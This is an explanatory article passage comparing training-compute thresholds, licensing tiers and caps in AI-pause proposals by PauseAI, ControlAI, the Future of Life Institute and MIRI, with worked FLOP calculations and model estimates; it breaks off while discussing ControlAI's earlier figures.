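# Compute caps and licensing thresholds in plans to pause or restrict AI development

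## Training compute, how it is measured, and the groups that would limit it

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic computers perform to produce an AI model. It has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020 for the large language models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a public database of such figures. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, and the European Union's AI Act of June 2024 each set a training compute threshold to identify models for extra scrutiny. The law article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* covers both.

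Some organisations want much stricter limits. ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and PauseAI all worry that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. People at each of them have published a plan to prevent this. The numbers in these plans are in different units and do not all measure the same thing, so this section starts with the arithmetic.

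### Operations, speed and numerical precision

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. "Floating-point" means that the computer stores each number as some digits plus an exponent, much like scientific notation. Training totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. Each step in the exponent multiplies the total by ten, so a run of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times larger than one of 10^24. According to Epoch AI, if everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, 10^26 of them would take about 400 million years.

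FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the compute that goes into a model to the distance a car has travelled, and on that analogy FLOP/s is the car's speed. The spelling causes a lot of confusion. The chip designer NVIDIA writes "teraFLOPS" for a speed (trillions of operations per second), while PauseAI writes "FLOPs" for a total number of operations.

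Most plans express hardware in terms of one NVIDIA chip, the H100, which data centres use for AI. The speed of an H100 depends on how many bits the chip spends on each number. Fewer bits mean a coarser number and faster arithmetic, and AI training tolerates coarse numbers well. NVIDIA (2023) lists these peak speeds for the standard version of the chip:

| Number format | Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | Peak speed with "sparsity" (TFLOP/s) |
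|---|---|---|
| 64-bit (FP64) | 34 | – |
| 32-bit (FP32) | 67 | – |
| 32-bit, trimmed for AI (TF32) | about 495 | 989 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 989 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The sparsity column assumes that the chip can skip multiplications by zero. NVIDIA prints only these higher figures for the last three formats, and the speeds without sparsity are half as high, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page explains. A calculation could therefore use about 0.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s or 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the same chip, with both numbers based on the manufacturer's figures.

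The choice of number format already affects one of the plans. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, equates 10^18 FLOP/s very roughly with 1,000 H100s or 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. That implies 10^15 FLOP/s for each H100, which is its 16-bit speed without sparsity, and 10^16 for each B200. One generation of chips does not bring a tenfold gain at equal precision. Aguirre does not state his formats, but he probably used the 16-bit speed for the H100 and a 4-bit speed for the B200 (NVIDIA lists no 4-bit speed for the H100). At 16 bits, a B200 is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so reaching 10^18 FLOP/s would take about 400 B200s. If a rule sets a limit in FLOP/s without naming a format, the number of chips it allows can therefore vary about fourfold depending on who does the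 counting.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, specifies the number format by defining an H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit format, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. It also gives the chip's "total processing performance", which is its speed multiplied by the number of bits, as 989 × 16 = 15,824. The 8-bit speed gives nearly the same result (1,979 × 8 = 15,832), so this measure removes most of the ambiguity about which format to use.

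Counting the total operations in a training run also requires a rule for numerical precision. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues uses either the 16-bit equivalent of the operations or the plain number of operations, whichever is higher. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends in its brief *Measuring Training Compute* that every operation count the same whatever its precision. Both rules count a run of 10^24 operations in 8-bit format as 10^24. The totals differ only when the developer uses more than 16 bits. If one converts in proportion to the bits, 10^24 operations in 32-bit format count as 2 × 10^24 under the treaty draft and as 10^24 under the industry brief. Developers of large models now mostly train in 16 or 8 bits, so the two rules usually give the same total for these models.

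A developer who trains in 8-bit format gets twice as many operations per second from the same H100-equivalent, and both conventions count all of them. Any conversion between a number of chips and a number of FLOP is therefore uncertain by a factor of two, even before other sources of error.

### Limiting the run, the speed or the chips

A rule can limit the total FLOP used to train a model, however long training takes. It can limit the speed of computation, in FLOP/s. It can also limit how much hardware someone may keep in one place without telling the authorities, even if the chips are switched off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight published plans, describes thresholds in total compute and in processing speed as alternative ways to specify the same kind of limit. They are very different for an inspector, who can check processing speed by counting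 chips but has to work out total compute from records or by reconstructing what the chips did.

One formula connects the three:

time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip in FLOP/s × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a cluster reaches in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI estimates that large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30 percent for language models when the true value is unknown.

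Suppose a company trains a model using 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s, at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilisation. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the cluster has a peak speed of 10^19 FLOP/s and an effective speed of 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The run therefore takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. It would take 39 days at 30 percent utilisation and 23 days at 50 percent. In 8-bit format at 40 percent utilisation, it would take about two weeks.

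The formula also shows what each kind of limit leaves open. Someone limited to 1,000 chips can still complete the same run in 289 days if nobody checks what the chips are doing. A cap on total training compute without any control of hardware depends on developers reporting the total honestly. Scher and colleagues therefore use both, and their limit on unmonitored hardware is meant to make a secret, forbidden run impractically slow. Aguirre adds a limit on speed for a different reason. He wants to restrict how much computation goes into training a model and also how fast the trained model may run to produce outputs, which is called inference. A cap on training compute does not limit inference speed.

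### How large known models are, and what they cost

Few developers publish their training compute, so most figures are estimates by outsiders. Sevilla and colleagues describe two ways to make one. The first counts the operations in the model itself:

training compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

The 2 is there because each connection in the network needs one multiplication and one addition. The 3 is there because adjusting the network after each example takes about twice as much computation as running it. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 has 175 billion connections, called parameters, and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Its training therefore took 2 × 175 billion × 3 × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

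Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the chip-hours used by the chip's peak speed and its utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained its Grok 4 model with 246 million H100-hours. An H100's peak 16-bit speed is 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second, so full utilisation would give 246 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12, or 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's published figure is about 5 × 10^26, which implies a utilisation of 57 percent relative to the chips' peak 16-bit speed, or 28 percent relative to their peak 8-bit speed. Epoch warns that xAI's public statements are vague and that both the hours and the FLOP are quite uncertain.

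The Frontier Model Forum accepts a cruder version of the hardware method, which multiplies chip-days by peak speed. When utilisation is between 30 and 50 percent, this gives two to three times the compute that counting operations would give. The overestimate is cautious, but a firm close to a legal limit would have good reason to count operations instead.

Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, using rental prices of around $2 per H100-hour. Dividing that by the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP gives about one dollar per 10^18 FLOP. The cost column below uses that rate, and the time column applies the formula to 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation.

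| Training compute | Models of about this size | Approximate cost | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | small test versions of GPT-3, 2 × 10^22 | $10,000 | 7 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | GPT-3, 3 × 10^23 | $100,000 | 3 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-V3, 3 × 10^24; gpt-oss-120B, 5 × 10^24 | $1 million | 29 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10^25; GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 | $10 million | 9 to 10 months |
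| 10^26 FLOP | Grok 3, 3 × 10^26; Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | $100 million | 8 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | none confirmed | $1 billion | 79 years |

The cost and time in each row are for the round number on the left. Grok 4, for instance, comes to about five times the figures in its row.

The costs in the table cover only rented chips for the training run, not salaries, failed attempts or experiments. They also use recent prices, and chips used to do less work per dollar, so older models cost their developers considerably more than the table suggests. At the Grok 4 rate, training a GPT-3-sized model would cost about $300,000, whereas PauseAI (2024) still put the cost at millions of dollars.

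The quality of the model estimates varies a lot. Scher and colleagues take the DeepSeek and gpt-oss figures from Epoch AI's database. Both models are easier to assess because DeepSeek and OpenAI released them openly. For Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI inferred the compute from the model's benchmark scores, labels the result "low-precision" and notes only that the model is close to GPT-4 in training compute. Most published estimates cover just the final main training run, not the earlier tests or later refinements. There is no agreed standard for what "training compute" includes, and the plans differ on it too.

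Compute estimates are least certain for the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, and Epoch extrapolates to around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Its 2026 overview still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, a 10^27 FLOP run would have followed Grok 4 within about five months. Some outside observers guess that the biggest models of 2026 have passed 10^27, but no developer has confirmed it. Epoch estimates that the data centre Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. By the formula above, it could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in about six weeks.

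A new flagship model does not always use more training compute than the one before it. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch's list, lists GPT-4.5 at 10^26.6 FLOP (about 4 × 10^26) and the later GPT-5 at 10^25.8 (about 6 × 10^25), so OpenAI apparently used less than a sixth as much compute to train GPT-5.

### Why compute

Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so compute serves as a substitute. Compute tracks capability only roughly. More of it lowers a model's error rate quite predictably, but particular skills can arrive suddenly, as arithmetic did in the test versions of GPT-3. GPT-5 and Grok 4 also show how rough the relation is; Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes Grok 4 as not markedly better than smaller rivals. Developers can estimate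 a run's compute before they start, which allows a rule to stop the run in advance. Outsiders can check it to some degree, because a large run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that an authority can keep chips away from someone far more easily than data or software. Very few companies are involved in making those chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call training compute the most suitable metric currently available, but for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. A ban needs a more accurate measure than a filter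 does, because it prevents a model from being built at all, while a filter only leads to a closer look. It is also a serious question how well any fixed threshold will hold up as methods and chips improve.

### The four groups and their plans

PauseAI is a campaign movement that wants a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems. Its proposal, a short page on its website, lists what it asks of governments. The version of 9 October 2024 defines these systems by comparison with GPT-4. A mirror site carries a later version, PauseAI (2025), dated 4 February 2025, with a reworded opening that no longer mentions GPT-4. A longer paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), describes a "Compute Pause Button". PauseAI's Joep Meindertsma is one of its eight authors, but six of the others sign as independents, so its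 details are not necessarily PauseAI's.

ControlAI, a campaign organisation led by Andrea Miotti, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024 as its own comprehensive plan against the risk of human extinction from AI.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. The numbers associated with it come from Aguirre's essay. FLI holds the copyright, but Aguirre is the only named author and writes in the first person, and the caps are his proposal. He says he would endorse *A Narrow Path*, though he expects it to need more political will than his own scheme.

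MIRI is a research institute whose president, Nate Soares, and founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Four members of its Technical Governance Team wrote the institute's treaty draft. They offer it as an example for governments to negotiate over and call its numbers best guesses that need further study.

| Group | Document | Date | Standing of the text |
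|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | *PauseAI Proposal* | October 2024, reworded February 2025 | the organisation's policy |
| PauseAI, through one co-author | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | June 2025 | proposal by eight authors |
| ControlAI | *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | the organisation's plan |
| Future of Life Institute | *Keep the Future Human* | 2025 | proposal by one author, Anthony Aguirre |
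| MIRI | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | November 2025 | illustrative draft by four staff researchers |

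## What a threshold triggers: notification, licence or prohibition

The EU's AI Act, ControlAI's licensing brief for governments and PauseAI's proposal all use a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but each treats a company planning a training run slightly above it differently. The Act requires the company to notify the European Commission and test the model for serious risks. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require it to apply for a licence before training starts. PauseAI would prohibit the run unless someone could guarantee that the model was safe.

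### Filter, gate and cap

A threshold can trigger notification, a licence requirement or a prohibition. A notification threshold identifies models for closer scrutiny. The developer has to report the run, test the model or share results, but doesn't need permission. Under a licence threshold, the developer has to wait for approval. A prohibition, or cap, forbids the run.

Setting a notification threshold too low does little harm, because it only gives developers of harmless models more forms to fill in and officials more to read. If it is too high, a developer may not have to report a dangerous model, though the authorities may still hear of it some other way. Mistakes in a licensing threshold do more harm. If it is too low, every harmless training run waits for a decision, and a small office with thousands of applications will either delay research or approve them unread. If it is too high,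 the first dangerous run starts before any official has reviewed it. A cap that is too low prevents developers from building harmless models that people would have used, while one that is too high may let someone legally build the kind of model it is meant to prevent.

If a threshold triggers testing, officials can correct it over time, because the results show which sizes of model are worrying. A cap produces no such evidence about the models above it.

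A small calculation shows how far this moves the line. A duty is worth imposing on models of a given size when

chance of catastrophe per model × damage × share of the damage the duty prevents > cost of the duty per model

Suppose that a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage (all the figures here are invented). A filter, meaning a threshold that triggers reporting, costs $100,000 per model and prevents a tenth of the damage, since officials will sometimes miss or ignore what the reports contain. It is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 100,000 ÷ (0.1 × 10^13), or one in ten million. A cap prevents 90 percent of the damage, but the world loses a model worth $1 billion. It is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds 10^9 ÷ (0.9 × 10^13), or about one in 9,000. If risk rises with training compute, the cap should therefore be set at a higher level of compute than the filter.

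Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, the stricter the requirement, the higher the threshold should be. They would not use compute to decide most of what a developer must do to make a model safe, because compute is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, and those abilities are only a rough guide to risk. But they accept some precautions above a compute threshold, such as security against theft, if the developer can drop them once tests show the model is harmless.

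MIRI's plan prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP at which President Biden's order required only a report. MIRI's threshold is stricter mostly because the damage it is trying to prevent is human extinction. If the damage in the example above were a hundred times greater, the cap would be worthwhile at a chance of catastrophe of about one in 900,000. Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, so they prefer to err on the low side. But a large enough damage figure would justify a cap at almost any size, including the sizes hobbyists use. Their draft leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unregulated, so they must judge either that the chance of catastrophe there is negligible or that policing such runs would be too burdensome.

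### Thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The provider may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of users.

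The American order of 2023 required less. Companies had to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, describe how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but they did not have to do any. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, and a separate reporting rule covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP/s. Heim and Koessler doubt that the biological threshold was useful. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundred times less compute than general models, so many small laboratories could cross it, and researchers know little about how compute relates to ability in that field. These thresholds stopped applying when Trump revoked the order in January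 2025.

Two states have since passed laws with compute thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Their developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold and requires developers to register with the state and report safety incidents.

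None of these measures prohibits a training run because of its size or requires a developer to get permission before starting one. A company may train a model with 10^28 FLOP in California if it meets the publication and reporting duties.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares these laws with proposals for international treaties and finds that the proposed treaties generally use lower figures, between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. The 2026 calls to slow AI down do not appear to include a new figure. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes Anthropic's June request to the major laboratories without one. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination on pace and international cooperation.

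### Who needs permission, and what they must show

The four groups would add approval requirements and compute caps. Aguirre's figures below come from the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, and MIRI's come from its treaty draft and its later *Summary* (2026).

| Plan | Free of compute-based approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | training up to 10^25 FLOP | training above 10^25 FLOP; data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s; applications built on a licensed model | four kinds of dangerous capability, at any size |
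| *Keep the Future Human* | most training, with registration above 10^25 FLOP | systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence; clusters able to reach 10^18 FLOP/s | training above 10^27 FLOP; inference above 10^20 FLOP/s |
| MIRI | training up to 10^22 FLOP | training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 FLOP |
| PauseAI | models below a certain size, for example 1 billion parameters | models above that size; every deployment | general AI above 10^25 FLOP or 10^12 parameters, or with abilities past a set level, unless its safety can be guaranteed |

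An applicant for the training licence ControlAI proposes must present a detailed plan for reducing risks. The plan must match the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, including a procedure for shutting down a system that poses unacceptable risk. ControlAI leaves the exact requirements to a safety board inside the new regulator, so how hard it is to get a licence would depend almost entirely on who sits on that board.

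The compute licence applies to cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s at 16 bits), which would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. A developer who rents chips for a large run therefore depends on two licences, its own and the chip owner's.

The third licence is for developers who build an application on an already licensed model, and approval is automatic if the application does not significantly increase capability. The brief does not specify who decides whether an increase is significant. If developers decide, the licence is in practice a notification, and the regulator learns of misjudged cases only afterwards.

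ControlAI also wants to ban some capabilities regardless of model size. The ban covers superintelligence, systems that can escape their designated environment, systems that improve or develop other AI systems, and systems for which nobody can produce a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the system will not cause specified harms. The ban on systems that improve or develop others would affect current practice, because developers already use models to write code and training data for their successors. A developer that breaks a ban could lose its licences and face prosecution, and the regulator could delete its systems. The British version of the brief, which would make the existing AI Security Institute the regulator, does not list these penalties. Both versions would let the board order the shutdown of a model or an application.

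Aguirre ties approval to what a system can do. His tiers, RT-0 to RT-4, depend on whether the system is strong in autonomy (carrying out long tasks with little human oversight), generality (handling a wide range of tasks, including new ones) and intelligence (matching human experts at the tasks it does best).

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | weak in all three | nothing | nothing |
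| RT-1 | strong in one | nothing | depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | strong in two | registration with the national authority | approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | strong in all three | approval of a safety and security plan | safety case that guarantees such a bound, plus requirements such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
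| RT-4 | any model above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in inference | prohibited | prohibited |

Aguirre's examples produce some odd results. He lists GPT-4 as strong in generality only, which makes it RT-1, with no duties before training. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board and video games, counts as strong in both generality and intelligence, so its developer would have had to register. A separate rule in a different appendix requires companies to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, which would have covered GPT-4, and Aguirre does not reconcile the two rules. The coding agents of 2026 do long tasks on their own, often at expert level, and would probably be RT-3.

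The larger difficulty is that developers need approval before training an RT-3 system, but nobody can be sure that a system is RT-3 until it exists. Developers would have to forecast their own tier, and a company that wants to avoid approval has a reason to forecast a low one. The registration rule helps because a developer can calculate FLOP in advance, and the authority can then question the forecast.

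Aguirre also uses a compute threshold to decide which liability rules apply. He would make anyone who builds and runs a highly general, capable and autonomous system liable for the harm it does, without proof of fault. Developers could return to ordinary liability by giving credible estimates that they stayed under a limit no higher than 10^26 FLOP in training and 10^19 FLOP/s in inference, a tenth of his caps. A company could cross that limit freely, but it would pay much more if its system did harm.

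Under MIRI's proposal, developers must declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which cost very roughly $10,000 to $1 million, and obtain approval for them. Inspectors then monitor each run, mainly to check that it uses only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into better algorithms, so a new technique in a mid-sized run would be evidence of forbidden research. ControlAI would require applicants to show a plan for managing danger, whereas MIRI would require them to show that the run contains nothing new. MIRI's condition is much easier for an inspector to check, but much harder for a university laboratory to work under.

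The authority can also stop a run it has already approved. Under Article IV of the treaty text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the developer may resume a halted run only with the agency's approval. The same article lets the agency presume approval for classes of activity it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, which would shorten the queue for approval.

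PauseAI proposes that an international agency approve every new training run above a certain size, and gives one billion parameters as an example. By the formula for training compute, training a model of that size on the 300 billion tokens of text used for GPT-3 takes 2 × 10^9 × 3 × 3 × 10^11, or 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. At about one dollar per 10^18 FLOP, this costs $1,800. A student could afford that, so the agency would receive a very large number of applications, most of them for harmless models. PauseAI exempts narrow systems, such as software that recognises cancer in images, from its cap, but does not clearly exempt them from this approval requirement.

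### What would lift a cap

PauseAI's cap has an exception for any model whose safety can be guaranteed. At present the cap still amounts to a prohibition, because nobody knows how to give such a guarantee for a general model of that size. PauseAI accepts that the problem may be unsolvable and says that, if so, nobody should ever train these systems. PauseAI would require strong democratic control even over a controllable system, and an April 2026 version of its proposal adds that a large enough coalition of opposing countries could veto the system's deployment.

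Neither Aguirre's cap nor MIRI's exempts a developer that proves its own model safe. Aguirre would keep his cap of 10^27 FLOP until countries agree to lift it. His international agency could raise the limit if the evidence reached something like provable safety, or lower it to offset better algorithms. Scher and colleagues name several possible conditions for lifting MIRI's cap, including a research field with years of success in aligning AI with human intentions, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse. World leaders might also want answers to unemployment and concentration of power first. None of these conditions is quantified, so a government that wanted to lift the cap and one that wanted to keep it could both claim to be applying the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) treats this as an open problem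 for such agreements in general.

The threshold figure can change more quickly than the conditions. In MIRI's draft, a technical body updates the thresholds, and its director-general can change the key ones for up to thirty days in an emergency, according to MIRI's *Summary*. After that, the change needs the unanimous approval of the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China.

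Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty in which the threshold triggers audits of the model and of the company's security and management. Development has to pause only if national AI safety institutes find the risk unacceptable. This spares harmless models and avoids having to choose one figure that separates safe from dangerous. But the approach needs tests that can tell safe models from dangerous ones, and the same review quotes the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The post *new ai safety treaty paper out* suggests that an institute could instead require developers to show that risks stay below quantified levels. If the standard of proof were strict enough, this would come close to PauseAI's cap.

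### Exempting an international laboratory

The figures in several of these plans come from a scheme in which only one institution may exceed the cap. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti (now of ControlAI) and Dennis (2023) proposed that a single, highly secure laboratory, supported by many governments, be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

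They suggest two thresholds for everyone else. Training runs at or above the lower "Frontier Threshold" come under mandatory national oversight, with monitoring, reporting and regular audits. Runs at or above the higher "Horizon Threshold" are prohibited by default. They suggest setting the Horizon Threshold at 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and give no figure for the Frontier Threshold.

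Miotti and Akash Wasil supplied one a month later in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Their draft sets a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP and a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24. Between the two, a developer must show that it follows safeguards such as information security rules, probabilistic risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. The draft leaves out MAGIC, but their *Taking control* (2023) allows development above the moratorium threshold only inside MAGIC.

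The argument for exempting MAGIC is that, with no competitors and no product to launch, it would be under no pressure to hurry and could stop whenever a result looked bad. Hausenloy and colleagues want it to start with models about as capable as existing ones, redesign them so that their safety can be proved, and only then move slowly towards more capable systems. They admit that centralisation could slow safety research, and warn that leaked MAGIC methods for making small models more capable could make the largest models elsewhere more dangerous.

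The case against letting MAGIC, an international laboratory, exceed the cap starts from the reason for having one, which is that nobody knows how to build these systems safely. An international staff would not know either. Scher and colleagues make this point about regulators and standards bodies, and it applies equally to an international laboratory, since it matters little who ran the laboratory if a system escapes control. If the cap is low enough that exceeding it is certainly harmless, governments will demand exemptions for their own important projects. If exceeding it might be catastrophic, MAGIC should not do so either. A rule that binds everybody is also easier to defend in public than one that forbids something as too dangerous and then lets a chosen group do it.

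This objection is strong against an unlimited exemption but weaker against the first stage of MAGIC's programme, which would repeat, under tighter security, a scale of training that companies had already reached without catastrophe. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for lifting their own restrictions. But they would want the safety research to succeed first, while MAGIC would do that research on models above the cap.

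Other schemes cap the laboratory too. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, one of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, reserves development above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and prohibits everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The laboratory could therefore use up to 250 times as much compute as anyone else, or about as much as it took to train GPT-4. The book's version of MIRI's treaty instead grants exceptions by activity. The Executive Council could, by a two-thirds vote, allow runs above 10^24 FLOP, under the agency's oversight, for uses such as safety evaluations or medical technology.

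## Limits set at the level of GPT-4: PauseAI and ControlAI

The idea of using an existing model as the stopping point reached a wide public in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Part of the idea came from OpenAI, which had written that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast their training compute grows. The letter said that time had come, but it asked for a halt, whereas OpenAI's limit would have let training runs keep growing, only more slowly.

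The letter contained no FLOP figure. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*, the Future of Life Institute responded to the objection that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. It said that most researchers consider total training compute a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it again did not specify the threshold. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so any number would have been based on an outsider's guess. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a paper critical of FLOP thresholds, lists an estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.

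### PauseAI's three tests

PauseAI turned the letter's phrase into numbers. On its proposal page of October 2024, it asks governments to allow the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if someone can guarantee their safety. A model counts as more powerful if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
- its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP;
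- its developer expects it to be more capable than GPT-4.

In the February 2025 version, PauseAI applies the rule to "general AI models" and replaces the last condition, which named GPT-4, with an expected score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics. OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4 percent for GPT-4, so the limit stayed at about GPT-4's level. PauseAI had rewritten other parts of the page by April 2026, and the numbers here are from the February 2025 version.

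If the outside estimate is right, GPT-4 used about twice the compute limit, so the rule for models "more powerful than GPT-4" would have stopped GPT-4 itself. PauseAI does not explain the discrepancy. The most likely reason is rounding, since 10^25 is the nearest power of ten to 2.2 × 10^25. The estimate could also be twice the true figure, in which case GPT-4 would be almost exactly at the limit.

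The parameter test rarely adds anything to the compute test for a model that uses all its parameters on every token. *Data-Centric AI Governance* puts the training compute of Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At six operations per parameter per token, that implies 6.3 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 7 × 10^10), or 15 trillion tokens of training text. A model trained on the same amount of text would reach 10^25 FLOP at 10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.5 × 10^13), or about 110 billion parameters, a ninth of PauseAI's limit.

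The parameter test matters for "mixture of experts" models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 of 2025 has slightly over 10^12 parameters but uses about 32 billion at a time. Moonshot trained it on about 15.5 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.55 × 10^13, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP. PauseAI's rule would forbid the model for its size, although its training used less than a third of the permitted compute. Heim and Koessler consider compute the better metric because an authority can monitor it more easily, and Scholefield and colleagues report that ControlAI's Andrea Miotti and his co-authors agree.

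The capability test is much stricter than the other two. The table applies each test to four models. The developers reported the MMLU scores for their own models, except GPT-3's, which comes from the researchers who created the exam.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | MMLU score | Under PauseAI's 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 175 billion | 44% | allowed |
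| Llama-3-70B (2024) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 70 billion | 82% | allowed |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 | 671 billion | 88.5% | forbidden by its score |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.2 × 10^25 | not published | 86.4% | forbidden by its compute and score |

When PauseAI published the 86 percent limit, a developer could already exceed it with a third of the permitted compute, since DeepSeek-V3 had come out in December 2024. PauseAI does not explain why it tests capability as well as size and compute. It probably wants to catch smaller models that better methods have made dangerous. The test is hard to apply because the developer has to predict an exam score before training. A developer that wants to stay under 86 percent can predict a low score or leave exam subjects out of the training text. According to Scholefield and colleagues, PauseAI warned that capabilities are hard to predict and that this part of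 its threshold may be hard to enforce.

PauseAI gives no reason for choosing 10^25 FLOP beyond the comparison with GPT-4. The 2025 page recommends a paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues for more detail. They call compute thresholds a pragmatic, indirect proxy for risk and value them partly because these build on existing policy, such as the EU AI Act. They give 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling, and crossing it would trigger "higher scrutiny." Koopmanschap and Barten, however, list the same figure as a prohibition in their comparison of plans.

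### ControlAI's figures from 2023 to 2025

Miotti's first proposals were much stricter than PauseAI's. In *Taking control*, he recommends a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT". The comparison fits the GPT-3.5 models that ChatGPT launched with in 2022, but not GPT-4, which took about 22 times as much compute as the cap would allow.

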